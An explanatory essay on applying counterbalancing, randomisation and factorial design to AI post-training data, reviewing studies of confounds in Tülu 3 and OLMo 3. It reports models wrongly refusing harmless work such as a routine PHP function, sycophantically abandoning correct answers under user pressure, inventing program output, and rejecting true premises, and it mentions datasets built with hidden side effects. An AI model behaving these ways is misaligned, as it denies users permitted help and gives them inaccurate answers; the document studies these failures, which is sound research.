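# Counterbalancing, randomisation and factorial design in post-training datasets

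## Why a training set resembles a badly controlled experiment

Counterbalancing, randomisation and factorial design are ways of arranging an experiment so that the variable under study does not vary together with another. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, developed much of the theory through field trials and published it in a 1935 book. If one fertiliser goes on all the plots near the river, a good harvest there may come from the fertiliser or from the soil, and measuring the harvest more carefully will not show which. To avoid this problem, Fisher assigned treatments to plots at random and varied several factors at once, in every combination. Psychologists had a similar problem with task order. People who do two tasks in one sitting are practised or tired by the second, so half of them do the tasks in reverse order. Survey researchers shuffle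 questions and answer options between respondents for much the same reason.

The same problem occurs in the data developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is the further training that makes it do so, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a series of stages with different data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses to example prompts. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers can train the model directly on these pairs, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), or first use them to train a reward model that can score any response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses,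 and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can supply the score instead.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the particular cases in post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop. Developers assemble this data from many smaller datasets, each with its own purpose and accidental patterns. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be unusually formal, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. This example is hypothetical, but the paper also traces real failures of this kind to the training data of Tülu 3, an open model.

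### A thousand prompts in a table

A hypothetical SFT dataset has 1,000 prompts, each worded formally or plainly, and each either calling for code or not. In experimental design, a factor is a variable the designer sets, a level is one of its values, and a cell is one combination of levels. Wording is a factor with two levels. The behaviour (writing code or answering in prose) also has two levels, which makes four cells. Calling the behaviour a factor stretches the term, though, since the designer cannot set it at will.

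Wording is also a nuisance variable, meaning it should not affect the behaviour the dataset is meant to teach. A nuisance variable becomes a confound when it varies together with the behaviour, so that nobody could use the data to separate their roles.

| Wording | Confounded: code wanted | Confounded: no code wanted | Balanced: code wanted | Balanced: no code wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 450 | 50 | 250 | 250 |
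| Plain | 50 | 450 | 250 | 250 |

A rule that ignores what the user asked for, and gives code for formal prompts and prose for plain ones, is right on 900 of the 1,000 examples in the confounded set. On the balanced set it is right on 500, no better than chance. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) describes a toy model of restaurant reviews (pizza and sushi, praise and complaint) that generates both tables from a single number α. The two large cells each hold a share (1 + α)/4 of the examples and the two small ones (1 − α)/4, so for positive α the rule is right with probability (1 + α)/2. The confounded set has α = 0.8 and the balanced set has α = 0.

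A coin flip is the right comparison only because half the prompts call for code. If only 200 of the 1,000 did, the set would be just as balanced with 100 formal and 100 plain prompts among those 200, and 400 of each among the other 800. But answering in prose every time would then score 80%, and knowing the wording would not improve on that. The effect of wording should therefore be measured by how much it improves on the best guess possible without it.

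At 90%, the content of the prompt still predicts the behaviour in all 1,000 cases, while the 100 prompts in the small cells contradict the wording rule. A learner that fitted those prompts properly would drop the wording rule. The two rules fit the data equally well only at α = 1, where the small cells are empty. Below α = 1 the damage is a matter of degree, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured it on reward models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They built six training sets of preference pairs, in which each pair had a prompt type (an ordinary request, or an attempt to draw out something harmful) and a labeller's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness). The two matched in a share ρ of the examples, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.0, the same scale as the 50% and 90% above. At ρ = 1.0, all three of their reward models did well on new pairs where type and objective matched,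 but scored just under 55% on mismatched pairs, where chance is 50%. As ρ fell, accuracy on the mismatched pairs rose for all three models.

Their other experiment shows why developers can miss the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between a response's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, then measured accuracy on pairs with the opposite correlation. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on these reversed pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. On pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown little of the harm. Both qualities counted towards the true reward, so the harm came from their correlation alone and not from an irrelevant feature.

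More data of the same sort does not help. With 100,000 prompts in the confounded proportions, wording still predicts the behaviour 90% of the time. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) make the point formally for preference pairs, using a simplified (log-linear) model. They call the features of a response that determine the preference core, and the rest spurious. DPO comes to rely on spurious features if chosen and rejected responses differ in them on average, as when chosen responses tend to be longer. It also does so if differences in spurious features correlate with differences in core features, and so partly predict the preference. Both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs are drawn from, so a larger sample does not remove them.

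### Deciding which features are spurious

A spurious feature predicts the right behaviour in the training data without determining it. One can test whether a feature determines the behaviour with an invariance test, which changes that feature, holds the core features fixed, and checks whether the right behaviour stays the same. In the coding example, "Kindly furnish a function that reverses a string" and "write me something that reverses a string, in Python" differ in formality, but both call for code, so formal wording is spurious.

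*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a corresponding requirement for models. Let Z be the nuisance variable and X(z) the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, all else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. This constrains the model's predictions, but a dataset builder first has to establish that the feature is spurious, meaning that it doesn't affect the right answer. A model should ignore wording, for example, only if changing the wording leaves the right answer the same.

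Counting how often features and answers occur together cannot show which correlations are harmful. Eisenstein's example reviews include two positive ones, "the pizza was delicious" and "the pizza wasn't disappointing", and two negative ones, "the pizza was disappointing" and "the pizza wasn't delicious". If all four are equally common, "wasn't" occurs in half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, and so does "delicious". Neither word predicts the verdict by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. So a feature can affect the answer without predicting it, and the reverse is also possible. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. This seems right, because the table of wording and code would look exactly the same if formal wording really were a request for code.

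Negation also shows that "spurious" can have a broader or narrower meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the right label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, while "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious because their definition depends only on sufficiency. Under the invariance test, "not" is a core feature, as in the prompt "explain how quicksort works, but do not write code", and a model that withholds code whenever the word appears has learned that feature badly. The narrower meaning, based on invariance, is more useful for building a dataset because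 it covers only the features that the builder can vary without changing the right answer.

The invariance test cannot detect that sort of bad learning, because deleting "not" is supposed to change the answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes both invariance tests and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should flip the right answer and check that the prediction flips too. Another option is to keep the feature and change the surrounding text, but that text introduces its own difficulties. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which shared words can be a misleading clue. On pairs where the sentences shared most of their words but one did not follow from the other, the model scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another.

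Response length is a harder case because some of its correlation with reward reflects the extra information that longer answers often contain. Length can look like a spurious feature because, as Lambert observes, average users often like longer answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. But in the experiments of *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), responses written to a request for full detail beat unrestricted ones, which beat deliberately concise ones, and the ranking followed the amount of information they carried. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward-model scores rise with length when the added text is informative, and level off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Veitch and colleagues describe the same structure in product reviews, where an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer,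 more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful.

Whether length passes the invariance test depends on what the editor holds fixed. Padding an answer with repetition doesn't improve it, so length in the sense of padding is spurious. Cutting a necessary step makes the answer worse, but that isn't a fair test of length because the edit also changes a core feature. A token count records both edits only as changes in length. The right length also varies with the request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a good summary is more concise than a good piece of creative writing. Length also becomes a core feature when a user asks for two sentences. A builder who balanced preference pairs on token count alone would treat necessary detail and padding as the same thing.

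Formal wording is a complicated case because a user's phrasing can be evidence of expertise. For *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) collected 1,270 queries from 40 students, who rated their own expertise for each query on a five-point scale. Given only the text and ten rated examples from the same student, a language model predicted the self-rating with an average error of 0.49 points, compared with 1.6 for random guessing. Adding data on typing rhythm reduced the error to 0.40. Phrasing is an imperfect clue because experts may simplify a question to save time, and novices may borrow technical terms they do not fully understand. The students also preferred answers pitched at their level, rating them 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers.

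A good assistant should use a user's vocabulary and phrasing to decide how much to explain, but these features are irrelevant to whether it should write code. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the behaviour in question. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave each analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious in their application.

The definition fails for prompts that leave the user's intention unclear. "Sort these names for me" may come from someone who wants a sorted list or from someone who wants a script. If people who write formally do want scripts more often, then wording is evidence of which one the user wants. The invariance test holds the intention fixed and so classes wording as spurious, but the model has no access to the intention, and its best guess does depend on the wording. The definition works where the content of the prompt determines the right behaviour.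 For other prompts, the builder has to decide whether the model may guess from style or should ask.

### What a dataset builder can assign

An experimenter assigns the treatment at random and measures the outcome. A dataset builder cannot assign the right behaviour at random, because it depends on the content of the prompt. Randomly answering requests for soup recipes with Python scripts would add wrong answers to the dataset. But the builder can randomise a nuisance variable, such as formal wording, within each behaviour. The builder chooses at random which prompts are worded formally, using the same probability for prompts that call for code and prompts that do not. Then P(formal | code) = P(formal | no code), apart from chance variation, and wording carries no information about the behaviour.

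Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take the comparison with experiments more literally. For them, a prompt and its two responses are the treatment, and the labeller's choice is the outcome. Their gold standard is to assign prompts and responses at random across a representative population. Most collection is opportunistic instead, with people writing their own prompts and then judging the replies. A medical expert who asks about niche topics may also like replies full of jargon, and nobody could tell from the data whether the topic or the reader accounts for the preference. Measuring what people prefer is a real experiment, with an effect to estimate. The comparison is less useful for SFT, where the builder already knows the right response, and even for preference data it covers only the labelling, not how a model learns a rule from the labels.

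Learning a rule differs from estimating an effect. In Fisher's crop experiments, an analyst compared averages for factors named in advance, whereas in training the optimiser can use any feature, or any mixture of features, that fits the examples. The builder already knows that wording should have no effect on whether the model writes code, and wants a model that behaves accordingly on new prompts. Randomisation supports an unbiased estimate in an experiment, but its guarantee is weaker in training. It ensures that wording alone offers no systematic advantage, but not that the model will attend to content.

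Experimenters can also fill every cell by assignment, whereas a dataset builder may find some cells nearly empty. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that professional topics seldom receive informal replies and that complete answers are seldom short. Somebody has to write the missing cases. The builder can assign less in reinforcement learning than in the other stages, because the builder chooses the prompts and the scoring but the model supplies the responses.

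Prompt wording can be assigned on a large scale. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) complain that synthetic user prompts nearly all share one well-punctuated, standard register. They had language models rewrite the user's side of existing conversations in the styles of invented people, with instructions to keep the request unchanged, and produced about 1.24 million conversations. A model acting as judge rated the intent as preserved in 96.6% of cases. On a stricter check, about three in four turns kept the exact request and nearly all kept its core, so changing the wording sometimes changes the content too. The pipeline also leaves some prompts, including requests for code, in their original wording because their format has to stay exact. This is sensible for code, but a builder who ran the pipeline over the balanced thousand prompts above would restyle only the requests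 for prose, and wording would again predict the behaviour.

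## Confounds found in real post-training data

Tülu 3's training data contains much the same link between formal prompts and code as the hypothetical table. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Tülu 3 by post-training Llama 3.1 and published the data, including about 940,000 SFT prompts, so researchers can check a suspected confound against the examples that may have caused it. Murray and colleagues did this with two tools. SURF looks for a behaviour that appears where it should not, and TURF searches the training data for the likely cause.

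### Searching for misplaced behaviour

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) only sends prompts and reads replies, so it also works on closed models. A search starts from a rubric, which describes a behaviour and where it would be out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right. The search also needs a list of prompt attributes, short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues used attributes that a language model had extracted from Tülu 3's SFT prompts.

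In each round, SURF chooses up to five attributes for each of about 360 prompts, and a language model writes each prompt to fit its attributes. The model under test replies, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, so an attribute found in three prompts scoring 90, 80 and 75 has a weight of 245. In the next round, SURF chooses attributes in proportion to these weights. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate searches find different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel.

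The search covered five behaviours in Tülu 3 and six commercial models from late 2025, and collected 75 results for each behaviour in each model. For wrongful refusals, all 75 results were real failures for four of the commercial models, compared with only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one such refusal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not write a routine PHP function, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. For wrongful contradiction, the share of real failures ranged from 9% for Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3. These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often ordinary users meet such failures. Tülu 3's high rates may also be partly due to the attribute list, which came from its own training prompts.

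Rewording the prompts lowered failure rates only slightly, though. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. Failure rates mostly stayed in the tens of percent.

Outsiders can find it hard to guess what triggers a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Nobody can trace that difference to its source without Anthropic's training data.

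### Tracing a behaviour to its source

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) takes one bad reply and looks for the prompt attribute that may have triggered it. First, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training response. TURF then groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. Given a bad reply, one judge model lists ten of its attributes without seeing the rubric, and a second judge uses the rubric to pick the three most responsible for the failure. For each of these three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs alongside them. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count.

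Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for. TURF identified very formal vocabulary as the suspected trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. A user who asks Tülu 3 to elucidate a point about language may therefore get a program.

The count of 831 shows that prompts for code tend to be formal, but it is incomplete evidence of a confound because a feature shared by every prompt in the dataset would score at least as high. For a confound, formal wording must also be rarer among the other prompts, which TURF's count does not measure. The 85% figure is better evidence because it measures where the word occurs.

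Murray and colleagues tested a confound in Tülu 3's SFT data between LaTeX, the markup used to typeset mathematics, and SymPy, a Python library for algebra. NuminaMath, one of the mathematics datasets, supplies 6.8% of that data. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts but in 0.07% of those in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of its responses use SymPy. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it may invent the program's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another mathematics dataset without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell, because the invented results were often wrong.

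Formatting also affected how much the model reasoned. Tülu 3's data includes exercises in extracting facts from a passage, with headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, changed little on the same questions, so the new format is unlikely to have just made them harder.

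A confound can also come from very few examples. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, yet the model sometimes also credits Ai2 with other companies' models. The data contains several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refuses to answer a range of harmless questions about that phone.

Some of the failures came simply from bad examples. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a plain question with a short story because its training data contains many such responses, including one to a parent who wanted to encourage a child to read. These responses are wrong in themselves, so the remedy is to delete them, and balancing them with other examples would be pointless.

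### Changing the data to test the cause

Tracing finds a correlation between a feature of the data and a behaviour of the model, so Murray and colleagues changed the data and retrained to test whether one causes the other. Their main test concerned questions of the form "When did X invent Y?". The CoCoNot dataset contributes about 11,000 prompts that teach Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of them use this format with a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, which the model should reject. But Tülu 3 also learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

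In the earlier table's terms, the question format is a nuisance variable, and the cell for true inventions had too few examples to offset the 250 rejections. Removing false inventions from the dataset made the model reject fewer true ones, and so did adding true inventions with correct answers. The model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions in every condition, so it kept the behaviour the dataset was meant to teach.

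Leaving out all of CoCoNot also lowered the rate at which the model rejected true inventions, so the prompts in that dataset unrelated to inventions contributed to the problem. Balancing only the invention questions would address the link between their format and rejection, but would leave the model's general tendency to contradict.

A second experiment used a harmless behaviour of Tülu 3, which often ends a solution with "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics problem has two numbered parts. The pattern occurs in over 100,000 training examples, and 93% of responses to such problems contain the phrase. Murray and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it removed. A model trained without the phrase in SFT never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. How often the other models used it depended on the mixture. This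 fits the earlier evidence from reward models that the harm from a confound is graded.

The invention questions also revealed a nuisance variable that a builder could easily overlook. When Murray and colleagues placed other exchanges before the question, Tülu 3 wrongly rejected fewer true inventions, even if those exchanges were themselves rejections. They suggest that the model had learned the habit for short, standalone questions because the training examples had that form. If so, the absence of earlier conversation was part of the trigger.

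Later training did not reliably remove what SFT had taught. Ai2 released versions of Tülu 3 from after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues added a trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much the behaviour increased in each version. Some effects grew and others shrank, with no pattern they could predict, but they generally did not disappear. Even the invented SymPy results persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics, where wrong answers receive no reward. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions share the same SFT data, and all three learned the correlations tested, the smallest most consistently. However, the experiments that changed the data stopped at SFT, so they do not show how much balancing the SFT data would improve a finished model.

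### Sentence structure in place of subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines a confound between subject area and syntactic template, which is the order of the parts of speech in a text. Templates are harder to spot than a word like "elucidate", which an ordinary text search can count. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions with that template concern geography, a model may treat the template as a sign of the subject. In the paper's opening example, a model given the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still answers "France". The paper counts a template as spuriously predictive if it is much more frequent within one subject area than in the dataset as a whole.

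Shaib and colleagues tested this in a controlled setting with a dataset of 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each example links two names by a relation, such as a place and its country or a person and their occupation. Each relation had its own template, so template and relation matched in every training example (α = 1 in the earlier table). The templates used neutral wording such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The team trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, and tested each on completing pairs in the relation's own template and in templates borrowed from other relations.

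With the exact training wording, the models were 92% to 94% accurate in the relation's own template and 40% to 51% accurate in a borrowed one. Accuracy fell most for the largest model, from 94% to 40%. Meaning had little influence in the original templates. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites, so that the sentence denied any connection between the names, the models still completed the pair at least 90% of the time.

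Two details of the experiment limit what it shows about syntax. Accuracy in the relation's own template fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the template but the parts of speech stayed the same, so the models must have used more than the order of the parts of speech, perhaps a familiar pattern combined with fluent wording. Shaib and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on data that spread the templates across all the relations. Some of the drop might come from the difficulty of any unfamiliar combination, and that comparison would have shown how much.

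They then looked for the same effect in finished models, using tasks from FLAN, a collection that places many examples into a fixed set of templates. Of the models tested, only OLMo 2 7B is known to have trained on this data. On a tweet sentiment task, with synonyms replacing the original words, its accuracy was 85% for "in-domain" templates and 48% for the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% and 36% respectively.

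This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the study counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model had already answered that example correctly in that template. Templates that the model happened to handle well would count as in-domain whatever the training data contained, and the model would probably still handle them well after a change of synonyms. Some gap would therefore appear even without a confound.

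### When the author of a response is the confound

In preference data, the model that wrote a response can be a confound. OLMo 3, another open model from Ai2, was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, the developers had Qwen3 32B write every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B write every rejected one. This method, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between a strong and a weak model, so nobody has to judge each pair. But any other difference between the two models also correlates with the labels.

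One such difference is sycophantic agreement, the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and the score was how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

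Blank and colleagues then trained the SFT model on the delta-learning pairs alone. With the original labels, sycophantic agreement reached 35% (38.1% in their detailed results). With the labels reversed, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, it was 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and the same two teachers.

Reversing the labels does not solve the problem, because it also trains the model to imitate the weaker teacher. Accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% after SFT to 39%, partly because a fifth of the replies contained no readable choice. The model also did not become firm in general. When the user named a particular wrong answer, it gave way 82% of the time, compared with 99% for the model trained on the original labels.

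In Tülu 3's preference data, a judge model selected the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of many models. DPO on this data lowered sycophantic agreement from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen3 teachers, DPO raised the rate to 27%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Since the prompts and the starting model had not changed, the difference must come from the responses and how they were paired.

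The mathematics of DPO suggests why the teachers' rates matter. DPO behaves as if each response y had a reward

r(y) = β ln(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_θ(y) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. If teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), the log of how much likelier C is than R to write y. Quality does not appear in this formula. A reply that gives in to the user is about 22 times likelier from Qwen3 32B than from Qwen3 0.6B, so it should earn a high reward.

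Blank and colleagues therefore used ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement, to predict the rate in the trained model. They trained 15 new models with different pairs of teachers, always from the same family. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation between the trained models (R² = 0.76). These are three of the pairs, each in both directions:

| Chosen teacher (own rate) | Rejected teacher (own rate) | ln(s_C/s_R) | Rate in trained model |
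|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |

The last two rows do not fit. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, but choosing its responses doubled the trained model's sycophancy rate from its post-SFT level of 12%. The regression may be confounded, because in most of the pairs the more sycophantic teacher is also the larger one. The OLMo 2 pair separates the two explanations, and its result followed sycophancy, whereas the result for these two Qwen3 models followed size. The experiments clearly show that the choice of teachers changes the behaviour, but it is less clear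 which difference between the teachers is responsible.

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses also matters. Six other training methods that learn from both produced at least as much sycophantic agreement as the original DPO stage. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate only to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Much of the effect therefore depends on pairing the two teachers, and a developer who inspected only the chosen responses would miss it.

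### Why single examples did not reveal it

OLMo 3's preference pairs don't openly teach sycophantic agreement. Only 4% of them contain more than one exchange, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, the user usually asks for missing facts to be added, and both responses comply. They also had a language model rate how far each response agreed with the user's stance, and it found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Anyone who read these examples would expect training on them to make a model less sycophantic.

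Blank and colleagues next tried to find the harmful pairs using the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). They measured how DPO changes the activations on the sycophancy test, and how the activations differ between the two responses in each training pair. They then removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to the change from DPO. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophantic agreement.

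The number of pairs needed to produce the behaviour helps to explain this failure. Training on random samples of the delta-learning pairs gave a rate of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000, the last being about the same rate as the original DPO model. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had come from the delta-learning part, 65,000 delta-learning pairs would have remained, along with the pairs from other teachers. If each pair carries a small and roughly equal part of the signal, there is no small group of bad examples for a filter to find.

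Another test supports this account. Blank and colleagues selected the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that should most encourage giving in to social pressure, using a score based on how a system prompt shifts the model's probabilities. Models trained on these pairs were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than models trained on random pairs. The same selection method worked on an older preference dataset without fixed teachers, so a faulty method does not explain the small difference. All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual question, so the effect in larger models may differ.

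Brand preferences may be a similar case. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports a search of the same 260,000 OLMo 3 pairs for requests for advice in 26 categories. The chosen responses named the brand in question first only three times, and the rejected responses did so once. So few mentions could hardly teach a preference directly, but the search does not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

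Researchers can also build datasets with hidden effects on purpose. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary post-training data but each cause one of eight unrelated behaviours. Leading language models predicted these side effects better than people did. Because the search selected for surprise, the collection shows that such datasets can exist, but not how common they are in practice.

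In OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, one teacher wrote every chosen response and the other wrote every rejected one, so teacher and label are confounded. A table listing each response's teacher beside its label makes this obvious. A builder could separate the two by giving each teacher both roles, but only with a record of which model wrote each response. Tülu 3's preference data lacks this record, so Blank and colleagues could not calculate how sycophantic its teachers had been on average.

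## Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means arranging examples so that each level of a nuisance variable occurs equally often with each behaviour. In preference data from two teachers, for example, each teacher writes half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones, so knowing the teacher doesn't help predict the label. If some behaviours have more examples than others, each level must make up the same share of every behaviour's examples.

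Equal numbers of each behaviour do not guarantee this. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning dataset with one harmless prompt for every harmful one. The harmful prompts come from three safety datasets. Most of the harmless ones are general requests, such as describing the mood of a poem, and 10% come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Suppose that an alarming word appears in 80% of the harmful prompts, all of the OR-Bench prompts and none of the other harmless ones. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, refusing whenever an alarming word appears would be right for 800 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones, or 85% of the set.

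### Showing a judge both orders

In the simplest classical form, the AB/BA design, half the participants do task A before task B and the other half do B before A. Suppose the true scores are a and b, and practice adds p to the score on whichever task comes second. The first group scores a and b + p, and the second group scores a + p and b. Averaged over both groups, the scores are a + p/2 and b + p/2, so the practice effect cancels and their difference is a − b.

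Counterbalancing works only if going second helps both tasks equally. If doing A first adds a further c_A to the score on B, and doing B first adds c_B to the score on A, the measured difference between A and B becomes a − b + (c_B − c_A)/2. These extra terms are called carry-over effects, and reversing the order cancels them only if they are equal.

The closest counterpart in post-training is a judge model that compares two responses and picks the better one. The position of a response is a nuisance variable, so the dataset builder can include every pair twice, once in each order, to put the better response first in exactly half of the examples.

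*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of training without counterbalancing. The researchers trained judges with 7 billion parameters to choose between two descriptions of the emotions in a video. The preferred description was in the same position in 1,000 of their 1,625 pairs. After training on a single order, a judge scored 79.7 out of 100 with the test pairs in one order and 30.9 in the other.

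In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several remedies on a judge trained by reinforcement learning. They used 22,000 synthetic pairs whose better response was known in advance. The rejected response either had a wrong final answer, for mathematics, or answered an altered version of the prompt, for general requests. The judge wrote its reasoning and then a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict was correct. The table compares four versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on two benchmarks, PPE Correctness (about 12,700 pairs) and JudgeBench (350 pairs). A flip is a verdict that changes when the responses swap places.

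| Training | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair once, in random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, reward only if both verdicts are right | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| One response at a time, with a score for each | 53.8% | 9.4% (ties) | 57.7% | 8.0% (ties) |

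Using both orders made almost no difference on PPE. One reason may be that the random order was already close to balanced, so the comparison was between approximate and exact balance. Yang and colleagues' judge, by contrast, learned from data in which position predicted the answer. Using both orders helped more on JudgeBench, but the gain of 5.4 percentage points amounts to about 19 pairs. The judge trained on both orders was 63.1% accurate in one order and 51.4% in the other, so position still affected its judgments despite the balanced data.

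The larger gain on PPE in the third row may come from how the reward treats a judge that always picks the first response. On balanced data, this judge gets an average reward of 0.5, the same as random guessing, so balancing removes the advantage of the habit but doesn't make it worse than guessing. If the reward requires correct verdicts in both orders, always picking the first response gets nothing, while random guessing gets 0.25. The judge in the last row sees one response at a time, so it has no position to prefer. Its equivalent of a flip is a tie, where both responses get the same score.

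### Latin squares and Williams designs

Four tasks have 24 possible orders, which is often too many to use. A Latin square uses only four of them. It is a grid with as many rows and columns as symbols, in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. If the rows are participants, the columns are positions and the symbols are tasks, every task occurs once in each position.

Counterbalancing is easy to apply to multiple-choice questions. With four options, a builder can make four copies of each question and shift the options by one place in each copy. The right answer is then A, B, C and D once each, so always answering "C" is right only a quarter of the time. A builder can also balance the letters by using each question once and spreading the right answers evenly over the four letters, which takes a quarter as many examples.

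A Latin square can also balance three variables that have nothing to do with order. Suppose four teacher models, A to D, write SFT responses in four subjects and four formats:

| Subject | Prose | List | Table | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C | D |
| History | B | C | D | A |
| Biology | C | D | A | B |
| Law | D | A | B | C |

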